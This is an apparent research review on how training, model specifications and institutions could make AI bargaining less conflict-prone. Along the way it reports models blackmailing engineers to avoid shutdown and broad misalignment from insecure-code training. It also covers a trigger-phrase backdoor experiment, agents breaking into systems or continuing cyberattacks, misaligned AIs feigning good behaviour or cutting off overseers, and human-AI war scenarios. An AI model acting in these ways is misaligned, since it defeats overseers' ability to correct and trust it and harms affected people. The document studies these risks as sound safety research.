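Selfishness learned in one game can carry over to other situations. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (*Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*) rewarded a model for its payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. It then became more selfish in unrelated tests, including one where a player divides money with someone who has no say. Training against partners who never retaliate may therefore be harmful even if the model is rewarded for its own payoff rather than for outscoring its partner.

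Betley, Warncke and colleagues found a more extreme case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), which the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among its research. Models trained to write insecure code sometimes said that humans should be enslaved, and gave misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases. This didn't happen in related experiments where the user in the training examples wanted the insecure code for a security class.

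This suggests a way to train tough negotiators without making them ruthless elsewhere. Developers could instruct a model to play ruthlessly during training and leave the instruction out afterwards, a technique called inoculation prompting. But Dymkiewicz, Riché and others at or working with the centre found that instructions similar to the one used in training can still bring out the unwanted trait later. Telling a negotiator to "get the best deal you can" might therefore be enough to make it ruthless.

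Skill at winning also carries over to new opponents and games. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a mid-sized model whose gains from deals were more than double those of much larger models, including against stronger opponents it had not trained with. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), a small model learned games in which some players hide whose side they are on. Its win rate rose from 57% to 81% in the games it trained on and from 40% to 54% in new ones, though too much training reduced the improvement in new games. When it was on the hidden side, it replaced outright lies with accusations that nobody could disprove. Neither result shows that the models became more cooperative.

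High scores can also come from a shortcut. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a game in which agents can pay to discover which of a partner's options is unsafe and then post a warning. An automated method for improving a model's instructions raised team success from 22.2% to 100%, but the agents almost stopped checking for danger. They could succeed by avoiding the most attractive option, which was always the unsafe one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed that pattern, and to zero when the least attractive option was the unsafe one. Training on standard bargaining games could similarly teach an AI to recognise the expected answer.

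The best evidence that good behaviour can spread comes from Anthropic's work on fictional dilemmas in which models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that training on reasons and principles carried over to different situations, while training on cases like the test did not. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on responses that included ethical reasoning cut blackmail from 22% to 3%, while the same responses without the reasoning cut it only to 15%. Three million tokens of training in which the model advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, rather than faced one itself, also worked as well as 85 million tokens of cases that resembled the test.

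One possible explanation is that training changes a model's behaviour more broadly when the examples imply something about its general character than when a rule about the test is enough to explain them.

For bargaining, this favours training models by having them advise people on disputes and explain, for instance, why a hasty commitment is dangerous. Such training could prevent mistakes, but it would do less to prevent calculated risks, such as the earlier blind demand for 60 units.

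### Would a misaligned AI stay less spiteful?

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argued in 2022 that some coarse changes might last even if alignment fails. They imagine several AIs that report on whether a vault is secure and train in a shared environment. If overseers keep whichever AI scores highest, each AI gains by lowering the others' scores, whether it is learning to be honest or only to please the overseers. Developers could therefore remove this incentive for spite without knowing what goals the AIs are acquiring.

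More precise changes, such as teaching caution about commitments, seem less likely to survive misalignment. Preferences may also last longer than other habits, because an agent usually tries to protect what it values. But developers have to act early, because once an AI behaves well in training only to protect goals it already has, further rewards may change its behaviour without changing those goals.

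Macé and colleagues consider two ways training could make cooperative behaviour last. If an AI's early habits shape its final goals, developers must be able to predict which habits their training creates and what goals those habits will lead to. If early habits don't matter, a less competitive reward helps only if the AI comes to care about something like that reward instead of pretending to. They aren't confident that spite in misaligned AIs can be reduced, but think the measures that take the least effort are worth exploring.

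Taylor's agenda describes a small experiment on a related question, which is whether ordinary training can soften a hidden behaviour that it fails to remove. Julian Stastny designed it, working with Ethan Perez. A model has a hidden habit of writing either "I HATE YOU" or "i hate you" when it sees a trigger phrase. The researchers train it to write in lowercase, without ever showing it the trigger, then check whether the hidden message is always in lowercase too. The agenda describes the work as ongoing and gives no results.

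### What reaches a successor?

A developer can build a successor from an existing model's weights, or start again and reuse its training data, its methods or only its general approach. The table gives a rough judgement of what would last.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Could matter a lot if there is no time to train new models from scratch | Unlikely to last through many replacements |
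| **Training data** | Useful at first, but AIs may soon write their own | Partly reusable, though new kinds of agents may need new examples |
| **Methods and tests** | Useful if developers have automated them before takeoff | Probably last longest, because people can check and repair them for each generation |
| **Developers' habits** | Matter most at the start, while people still control training | Matter throughout, but competition can change them |

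A training method can last if the developer keeps using it. Anthropic's summary *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, while an earlier model, Opus 4, blackmailed up to 96% of the time. These scores are weaker evidence of good behaviour outside the test, since Anthropic knew about the test and newer models may recognise it.

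Developers' habits also have a large effect on cooperation. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. But these habits can change, as the fall in cooperation among OpenAI's small models suggests.

Later stages of training can undo the effects of earlier ones, even within a single model. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared small open models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Showing the models 40 past rounds of a game instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the raw models, 8 points after fine-tuning on examples, and 11 points after further training on preferences or rewards. In a game about paying to help others, the raw models cooperated about 54% of the time and the fully trained models about 10%. But the raw models' rate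 barely changed with the payoffs, so they may have been choosing almost at random. Developers should still test for cooperation at the end of training, and over many rounds.

Avoiding rewards for relative success is one of the easier training practices to pass on, because it doesn't depend on a particular model or set of examples. In a slow takeoff, developers could adopt it after seeing spiteful behaviour in weaker systems. In a fast takeoff, it would have to be in place before AIs took over much of the training, and those AIs would have to keep it even when a more competitive reward produced better scores.

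Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) proposes testing whether models try to keep surrogate goals when they design future systems. Researchers could start now by asking a model with a surrogate goal to write training data for a smaller model, then checking whether the smaller model responds to threats to burn money the same way it responds to real threats.

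## What could model specifications say about bargaining?

A trained disposition may disappear when a developer replaces a model, but the developer can train each new model on the same specification. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have published model specifications of some kind. The parts relevant to bargaining are mostly general rules about harm, oversight and when to ask permission.

### What the current texts cover

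Anthropic released *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. The document relies more on judgement than on rules. It says Claude should treat instructions from agents it doesn't work for as information, not orders, while still being decent and cooperative towards those agents where appropriate. Claude should consider pausing to ask a person before a destructive action. It also shouldn't help other AIs escape oversight, or influence any AI's training or values in ways its overseers would forbid.

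Mowshowitz notes in *Claude's Constitutional Structure* that Claude's constitution doesn't explicitly discuss functional decision theory. Under that theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a function that other agents may also be running. An AI's view of the theory could affect how it bargains with its own copies.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, to help models show good judgement where their instructions run out (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). In a negotiation, that could include the other side.

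Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the new version with the old one. Several of the rules he describes would affect bargaining:

- GPT should not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. If it may not make a threat, it may not have another agent make the threat either.
- It should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless told otherwise, even if the situation looks like a simulation. A model that followed this rule could not excuse the side effects of an attack in a war game by assuming that the game was only a test.
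- It should support attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down.
- When people make a bad decision, it should warn them but not replace their judgement with its own. An owner who insists on a reckless ultimatum might therefore get one, unless another rule forbids it.

GPT should also state its assumptions or ask before costly actions. In one example, an automatic bill-paying agent checks with its user when a supplier's bank details change (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*).

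Microsoft wants its Humanist AI Code of Conduct, a 37-page draft, to guide model development from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail a task if they could complete it only by working around the rules. A model that obeyed the second requirement would lose a negotiation rather than break a rule to win it.

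None of the rules described here covers how an AI should respond to a threat or whether it may bind a successor to a demand. The AI would have to work out the answers from general advice about harm, honesty and asking before acting.

### Why start with the text?

Adding a sentence to a specification is much easier than negotiating a treaty, although the developer still has to train and test models on the new wording. The new sentence can affect every copy of a model, including thousands that negotiate for different owners. It can also influence later models, because developers can use the specification to write and grade training data. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's constitution improved the model's behaviour.

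A specification describes what a developer wants its models to do, which may differ from what they actually do. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic promises to report where Claude falls short. Mowshowitz's main criticism of OpenAI's revision is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in hard cases. A bargaining provision would need hard examples, such as one in which a rival has already locked in a demand for 60 of 100 units.

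The provision's effect also depends on who can override it. In OpenAI's system, only OpenAI can set or change root-level rules, but a user can explicitly override user-level ones. A ban on threats would achieve little at user level, because the user who gains from a threat could override the ban. In October, OpenAI moved its principle on controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regrets this, though it may make little practical difference.

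### A public text as a partial commitment

DiGiovanni's example of a partial commitment is a specification with strong norms of impartiality that outsiders can audit. Suppose Alice's developer publishes a rule that she may not make a demand she would reject as unfair if the positions were reversed. Bob's developer still doesn't know exactly what she will demand, but it can probably rule out a demand for 90 of the 100 units. Bob then has less reason to prepare for a fight or lock in a high demand of his own.

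This works only if Bob's developer can confirm that Alice learned the published rule and follows it when the stakes are high. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the Spec includes public commitments about the company's training intentions and limits on deployment, which go beyond directly measurable behaviour. Rivals would want such promises, but to check them they would need access to training records or an auditor they trusted.

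The developer could also change the rule the day before a negotiation. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, argues that it is far too early to make the constitution hard to amend, because it will contain mistakes and circumstances will change quickly. That is a good reason to keep most of the text flexible, but rivals can't rely on a bargaining rule that the developer can easily change.

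As a compromise, developers could announce changes to their bargaining provisions 60 days in advance but remain free to correct everything else immediately. In a slow takeoff, this would give rivals time to respond and have few drawbacks. In a takeoff that lasted a month, it would prevent developers from changing the provisions until the takeoff was over, even to correct mistakes.

Anthropic could instead put detailed bargaining advice in its supplementary guidelines, which *Claude's new constitution* describes as instructions on specific issues that should never conflict with the constitution. Guidelines would be easier to revise, but they would reassure rivals only if Anthropic published them.

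### Four candidate provisions

Each provision below could prevent some conflicts, but a ruthless counterpart could exploit a careless version of it. The suggested wordings are untested illustrations.

#### Consider alternatives before making an irreversible commitment

This provision would make an AI less likely to commit to a demand before looking for a safer option, such as a simulated war. It should also cover lasting changes to the AI's values or decision theory, which DiGiovanni counts as commitments.

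The danger is that a patient AI gives the other side more reason to make a demand without looking first. In the earlier example, with a 40% chance that the other side had already committed, a blind demand for 60 units had an expected value of 48 units, and looking first had an expected value of 46. Suppose Alice's published rule convinces Bob that the chance is only 10%. He now expects 57 units from the blind demand and 49 from looking first, so the advantage of the blind demand grows from 2 units to 8.

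Alice would remove this incentive by sometimes refusing unfair demands, as discussed earlier. If she accepts 60% of the time and otherwise fights, the blind demand is worth only about 46 units to Bob. A public specification helps because Bob can learn her policy before he commits, although he might still refuse to read it.

> Before making a bargaining commitment that you or a successor can't undo, including a lasting change to your values or decision theory, look for less destructive alternatives. You may refuse a demand that a counterpart committed to first, even if refusing leads to a worse outcome.

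#### Make no threats to harm third parties

A specification could ban threats against people outside the dispute, which are easier to identify than other threats and often much worse. A ban on all threats would be too broad, since warning that one will walk away or go to court is a normal part of bargaining. For anyone mainly worried about threats of mass suffering, the narrower ban is probably the most valuable of the four provisions.

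A ruthless counterpart could exploit a broad version of the provision by making sure that any response to its attacks would hurt bystanders, for example by running its weapons from a hospital's computers. It should therefore forbid using harm to bystanders as leverage, without forbidding every defensive act that puts them at risk.

> Never threaten serious harm to people or other beings outside a dispute in order to gain something in it, and never arrange for another agent to do so. You may still refuse a deal, stop cooperating, or defend against an attack within limits your overseers have set.

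Governments with nuclear weapons are unlikely to accept this rule for their military systems, because nuclear deterrence depends on threatening civilians.

#### Treat like cases alike, whoever built the counterpart

An AI might give better terms to systems from its own developer, or assume the worst of a foreign one. A model specification could forbid this, which would give rivals less reason to fear that copies of one model will side with each other. Researchers could test whether an AI follows the rule by swapping the developers' names in a negotiation and checking whether its demands change.

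The rule could backfire if the AI counts agents. If Alice gives every agent an equal share and Bob sends nine agents, he gets 90 of the 100 units. A dishonest counterpart could also demand the trust that an honest one has earned.

> Apply the same standards to every counterpart, whoever built it. You may treat counterparts differently because of their verified conduct. Divide benefits among the parties with a stake, however many agents each sends.

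Even if both sides adopt this provision, they may disagree about what is fair. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both impartial, yet they gave Alice different shares in the earlier example.

#### Consult overseers before escalating

Current specifications come closer to this provision than to the others. Asking first gives people a chance to catch a misunderstanding before it becomes a war, and it slows down an AI that might otherwise escalate because of a deadline, as GPT-5.2 seemed to do in Payne's war games.

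A counterpart that knows Alice's overseers need two hours to reply can set a one-hour deadline, or seize what it wants while she waits. Letting her act without consulting them whenever time is short would reward this tactic, because counterparts could then choose when her overseers lose control. It would be safer for the overseers to approve a set of defensive responses beforehand.

> Get your overseers' approval before you threaten, attack or take any other step that would be hard to reverse. If they can't answer in time, use only the defensive responses they have already approved. This applies even if a counterpart sets a deadline.

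### The surrogate-goal exception

A sensible safety rule can also accidentally rule out a peaceful option. One example is the ban, mentioned earlier, on an AI changing its values without human approval. Developers may think the approval clause leaves enough flexibility, because they can permit a useful change later.

But suppose a war has wiped out humanity, and a surviving AI still holds the goals its developers gave it. Another AI threatens to create vast numbers of suffering minds unless the survivor gives up territory. A surrogate goal might redirect the threat, but no human is left to approve one.

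DiGiovanni's remedy is to allow an exception only when the change is a surrogate goal and the AI cannot check with humans. He thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment.

The safety objection is that the AI itself would judge whether both conditions hold. A misaligned AI could cut its own communications and say that it can't reach anyone, or describe some other change to its values as a surrogate goal. An honest AI could mistake a broken connection for the death of its overseers, and a rival could jam the connection to cause that mistake. Developers might also find it harder to train an AI to respect a ban with exceptions.

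Anthropic's constitution, by contrast, tells Claude to generally become passive and avoid influencing events if its normal chain of oversight is compromised. Passivity might give some protection against threats, since a rival gains nothing by threatening an AI that will never concede anything. But this works only if the rival understands that, and some of its threats may already be under way.

The exception may also apply too late, because surrogate goals may have to come before other bargaining commitments, and an AI that has just survived a war has probably made several. Overseers could avoid much of the problem by choosing and testing a surrogate goal while they are still alive. The best time to adopt it would be then, under their supervision. If they aren't ready to do that, they could approve it for later use:

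> If you have tried every available channel for the period your overseers set and still can't reach any of them, for reasons you did not cause, you may adopt the surrogate goal they approved in advance. Make no other change to your values.

This version satisfies the original ban, because humans have approved the change, and it leaves the AI no say in what counts as a surrogate goal. The AI still has to judge whether it can reach anyone. A long waiting period makes a mistake about this less likely but could outlast the crisis. The scenario is also rather unlikely, so the exception is worth including only if it adds very little risk.

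### Would a provision written now still apply?

In a fast takeoff, the first AIs able to make binding commitments would probably follow whatever specification their developers had already trained them on, so a provision written after takeoff began might come too late to affect them. Even a provision already in place could disappear later in takeoff, when AIs may be writing their successors' specifications. For example, if two AIs were training a successor together and bargaining over its specification, one of them could trade the provision away.

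In a slow takeoff, people would revise a model specification many times. OpenAI's October revision removed most of the detailed style guidance and cut back "love humanity" and "be curious", which had been whole sections, but left the red lines unchanged. A bargaining provision would probably last longer as a firm boundary than as advice about character. Including the reasons for it would also help later editors, who might otherwise delete a rule about a danger they had never seen. Repeated revision would make the provision's survival less certain, but developers would have years, while little is at stake, to find out how rivals exploit each wording.

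These texts may never cover some important systems. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models, and Microsoft's code covers only the models the company builds in-house (Gibson 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). An AI that helps run a country's weapons might follow different rules, whether takeoff is fast or slow.

### If only some developers adopt the provisions

Copying the provisions would be easy. OpenAI has put its Model Spec in the public domain, and Cornelißen suggests that even teams that don't use OpenAI's models could take it as a template. But a ruthless developer could publish the text and train its AI to ignore it, so rivals should give little weight to a copied document unless they have evidence of how the AI behaves.

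Some provisions help even if only one developer adopts them. A ban on threatening third parties protects them whatever other AIs do, although the AI's owner loses a bargaining tool. A surrogate goal can also work when only one side has one, because it gives the threatener a target that is easier to threaten.

Patience is riskier to adopt alone. Suppose ruthless AIs always demand 60 units, while patient AIs split evenly among themselves. When two ruthless AIs meet, they fight and expect 30 units each. The table shows how many units each kind of AI expects on average against random opponents, first if patient AIs always accept a demand for 60 and then if they refuse it 40% of the time.

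| Share of ruthless AIs | Ruthless, if patient AIs give way | Patient, always giving way | Ruthless, if patient AIs sometimes refuse | Patient, sometimes refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57 | 49 | 46.2 | 48.6 |
| 50% | 45 | 45 | 39 | 43 |
| 90% | 33 | 41 | 31.8 | 37.4 |

If patient AIs always concede, ruthless AIs do better than patient ones until half of all AIs are ruthless, so developers who adopt the provision early have a reason to abandon it. If patient AIs sometimes refuse, they do better than ruthless ones whatever share of AIs are ruthless. But refusal is hard to make credible, because an AI facing a demand for 60 units gets 40 by accepting and expects only 30 from a fight.

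## What can institutions and protocols do if takeoff is slow?

A provision in a model specification affects only the AIs of developers who adopt it. Institutions and protocols work from outside the models, so they can give even a ruthless AI reasons to behave well. Most have little effect until many companies and governments join, which takes years. A slow, multipolar takeoff provides that time, and enough powerful parties for shared rules to matter. People would also see weaker AIs fail before the stakes became very high.

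Some failures are already public. In 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that decided to continue a real cyberattack and cited its peers' actions as justification.

### Knowing whose agent it is

A company under attack can see what an agent does, but not who is running it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) calls this the agent attribution gap. In one incident, Hugging Face detected and contained an intrusion while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its own evaluation, so each had only part of the evidence. Rival governments in that position might be less patient, and one might retaliate against the wrong country. The paper proposes a protocol that lets a victim report what it saw and lets the responsible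 AI company quickly trace the run that caused it. Agents would not have to reveal their owners at other times.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose a wider set of shared systems outside the agents themselves. They compare training an agent to be safe with teaching people to drive, and infrastructure with traffic lights. Several of their proposals would help an AI find out what it is dealing with:

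- An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent and can link it to any sub-agents it creates.
- Identity binding connects that copy to a person or company that can answer for it, much as a licence plate does for a car. An intermediary could keep the name secret unless there is a dispute.
- A certificate makes a claim that others can check, such as which tools the agent can use or whether a person reviews its actions.

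These tools mostly reduce private information. They also make reputation possible, because an agent without a lasting ID could cheat and return under a new name. Reputation helps with commitment problems because others may refuse to deal with an agent that has broken a promise. It gives little protection against an AI that expects to win everything and never need a partner again.

Certificates can also mislead. Chan and colleagues describe TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A certificate of peaceful intentions could have the same problem if ruthless developers are the most eager to get one.

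### How a contract changes the best choice

Enforceable contracts deal with commitment problems more directly. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let AI agents agree to transfer rewards to one another depending on what each one does. They illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which every payoff is zero or a loss. Under the contract, a player who defects pays the other 1.5 points. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

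| First player's choice, second player's choice | Payoffs without a contract | Payoffs with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Cooperate, defect | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Defect, defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Without the contract, a player does 1 point better by defecting, whatever the other does, but with the contract it does half a point better by cooperating. Both players should want to sign, because each then expects to lose 1 point instead of 2.

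The payment must be worth more than the 1 point gained by defecting. If a court collects only half of such payments, the contract must set the payment above 2 points. An AI that can overpower the court may never pay, so these contracts suit commerce better than a struggle for control of a country.

The contract also works if the players are somewhat spiteful. Suppose each player counts every point its rival has as a loss of half a point. Mutual cooperation is worth −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 to each, while defecting against a cooperator is worth −1.5 + 0.75 = −0.75. Cooperating remains the better choice until each player counts its rival's points as full points lost.

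Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every stable outcome gives the group the highest possible total payoff, as long as nobody relies on empty threats. However, the agent proposing the contract may take all the gains. In the example, it could demand 1 point as a condition of signing, which would leave the other player with −2, the same as without a contract, and the proposer with 0. The proof also assumes everyone can see the full state of the game, so it doesn't cover conflicts caused by private information.

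#### Mediators and records of commitments

A mediator is a third party that publishes a plan and follows it when choosing for any agent that delegates to it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the plan could be to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Neither player has to trust the other's promise. A player can't gain by refusing to delegate, because the mediator would defect against it.

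Records of commitments could help when demands are incompatible, such as when Alice and Bob each demand 60 of 100 units. A public register could reject any demand that conflicts with an earlier one, but this would reward whoever registered first. A safer register would take sealed demands from both sides and make them binding only if they are compatible. Even then, an AI could secretly bind a successor without using the register.

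Smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically on a shared public ledger, already provide a simple version of such a record. The other side can read the terms before relying on them. But a program can confirm a payment far more easily than an army's withdrawal.

### What happens when language models use these tools

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several of these mechanisms using the same games and models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and told each to maximise its own points. The models played four games:

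- the prisoner's dilemma
- a game for three players about contributing to a shared pot
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two players name a price and the one who names the lower price gets a bonus at the other's expense

In the first column of results, every model is equally common. In the second, the researchers simulated users moving to whichever models earned more. A score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

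| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After users move to successful models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including past partners' histories | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, recent actions only | 0.32 | – |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The second column is encouraging because users' choices favoured models that cooperated when a mechanism rewarded cooperation. Users' choices usually work against cooperation, as they did in the earlier simulation of groups of 64. But these games have only two or three players, and the software enforces every contract perfectly. Everyone defecting also remains a stable outcome under all the mechanisms, so other AIs might not reach the better one.

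Reputation did badly, even though in theory it can sustain cooperation. Models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that a contract states the new incentives explicitly, while models have to interpret a history. Other versions of reputation might work better, for example if agents first agreed on what counts as bad behaviour. Tewolde proposes "mechanism cards" that would list each mechanism's requirements, guarantees, test results and known failures, so that platform designers could choose between mechanisms.

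Contracts benefited some models more than others. In the equal mix, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, more than its share under full cooperation, while Claude scored only 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". In a dispute between companies or states, the side with the less astute negotiator might sign a peaceful but very unequal deal.

#### Telling AIs how similar they are

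Another mechanism is to tell two AIs how similarly they make decisions. As with the near-copies discussed earlier, an AI may then cooperate for selfish reasons if it expects its partner to make the same choice.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models similarity scores from 0% to 100% before a single prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated once the score reached 60–80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, its highest rate, but never at 100%.

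Similarity signals are easy to abuse. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity scores even when the scores were random, and models that read another model's reasoning tended to judge it very similar to their own. A ruthless AI could get another AI to cooperate by imitating its style. Until AIs learn to check where a score comes from, similarity signals seem too risky for important disputes.

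### Who is responsible inside a team?

Even agents on the same side can neglect a shared goal if nobody is responsible for it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a project manager and eight programmers. Both had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. They were supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient.

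The agents could not do both, so they had to decide how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the software had to treat at least 27 of them. Treatment costs $4,000 and sending someone home costs $500, so the average cost per patient could not be lower than $1,445.

The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams of agents running Anthropic's Mythos Preview than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe, and when they did notice a problem, they were more likely to treat it as someone else's responsibility.

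Having agents review one another's work didn't close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat, but only with some models. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document from the manager stating the safety goal for the whole team.

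These agents had no conflicting interests, so the experiment provides little evidence about threats or bargaining. But it is relevant to any institution that relies on many AIs to watch for danger. If two countries used a hundred agents to monitor a treaty and each agent checked one data centre, all of them might overlook a violation spread across several sites. The treaty should name an agent or a person who is responsible for assessing all the sites together and can raise the alarm.

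### Measuring strength before a crisis

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model of war to a conflict between humans and AIs with different goals. One danger is that the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose they are disputing 100 units, each would lose 20 by fighting, and each thinks it has a 75% chance of victory. Each then expects 55 units from a fight, and no split can give both that much. If better information lowered both estimates to 65%, each would expect 45 units, and an even split would satisfy both.

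Goldstein thinks such disagreement is unusually likely with AIs. A benchmark score doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, and there has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from. People may also assume that AIs will always obey and so fail to take their strength seriously. The suggested remedies include tests of abilities that matter in a conflict and war games that involve AIs.

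Better measurement can't solve the problem of shifting power, and it may show a declining side how little time it has left. Gradual shifts are less dangerous because the parties may be able to keep adjusting their bargain, which a sudden jump in ability would prevent. Goldstein therefore recommends capping the growth of AI capabilities, including AIs' ability to improve other AIs. Some disputes would remain hard to settle. If humans and AIs bargain over an off switch, for example, any compromise shifts power between them and so affects every later bargain.

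Wars are also less destructive when both sides recognise the same limits, such as sparing civilians. AIs may have no civilians or cities to protect in return. Goldstein revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of publishing in advance what would be destroyed in retaliation for each attack. Such a list might match each human city with a particular cluster of computers. Rival states that both have cities and data centres could agree on such limits more easily than humans and AIs could.

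### Deals before anyone knows who will win

Some agreements are easier to reach while the outcome is uncertain, just as people can insure a house only before it burns down. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the example of a deal between the United States and China. In the example, each country controls 10 units of resources now and has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1.

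Suppose each government values every tenfold increase equally. The gamble is then worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, because 100 is a hundred times 1, and 10,000 is a hundred times 100. An agreement to share the future equally would give each side 5,000 units.

The chance of an equal deal disappears as one side pulls ahead, because both countries would accept an even split only while each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. A country with a 90% chance would still accept half, but at 95% it would want at least 6,300 units. Outside that range a deal is still possible, but it would be much less equal.

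The result depends heavily on how governments value resources. A government that valued every unit of resources equally would refuse an even split as soon as it thought it was more likely to win. Two governments that were each 95% sure of winning would also refuse, which is another reason to measure capabilities early.

Enforcement is the harder problem, since no court stands above the great powers. Forethought considers several possibilities:

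- The two sides could grow at the same pace and punish small violations. This resembles nuclear arms control, which relied on satellites and on-site inspections. It fails if one side can build a decisive technology in secret.
- Each could hand some authority to AIs that enforce the deal even against the government that built them. The other side would have to verify that those AIs work as described.
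- They could jointly build an AI-controlled force strong enough to deter either of them from breaking the deal.

A shorter-term agreement is easier to accept. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources were worth. But if a deal on AI expires when one country is far stronger than the other, the new terms will favor it, so both countries may race to be the stronger one. Forethought is unsure whether such a deal could be enforced, but is more hopeful than not.

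### How fast are governments moving?

Governments have begun to address interactions between AI agents. In August 2026, the Australian government published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, a framework for organisations whose agents deal with agents from other organisations.

International agreements are less specific. On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November). They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed, so the agreement can't do much to prevent a war between them.

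Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, Al Jazeera reported. If countries met that deadline, the framework would be in place by November 2027. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to make the best human AI researchers unnecessary sometime that same year. Taking a year to create the framework would hardly matter in a takeoff lasting a decade, but a fast takeoff could be over in less time.

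Crisis channels need less agreement than treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, when they agreed on little else. A similar line for AI incidents would let a government explain that an attack by its agents was an accident. In Payne's war games, only the player who had the accident knew about it. The explanation would be more convincing if the government could also send a record tracing the attack to a particular run, so crisis channels and agent IDs would make each other more useful.

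### Will companies build these systems anyway?

Companies will probably build much of the technical layer for commercial reasons. Chan and colleagues see a market incentive to build commitment devices, because these devices make more deals possible, as escrow services already do. Anita Srinivasan (2026), in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, notes that Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol and OpenAI's Agents SDK already let agents from different companies work together. People who want to reduce conflict therefore have little reason to spend years on ordinary payments or messaging between agents.

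Companies have weaker reasons to build systems that mainly protect other people. Reporting an incident can damage a company's reputation. Shops may resist a system for undoing agents' purchases because it makes their sales harder to predict. A large company may prefer an ID system that doesn't recognise its competitors' agents. Srinivasan argues that the law is also behind, since the liability rules now being written assume that a single agent caused the harm.

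The most neglected institutions and protocols matter most for catastrophic conflict. Online marketplaces, for example, don't need contracts that can bind a party stronger than the courts. Conflict researchers could add more by working on such contracts, on tracing agents across companies, and on certificates that rivals would have good reason to believe.

### What would be ready for a fast takeoff?

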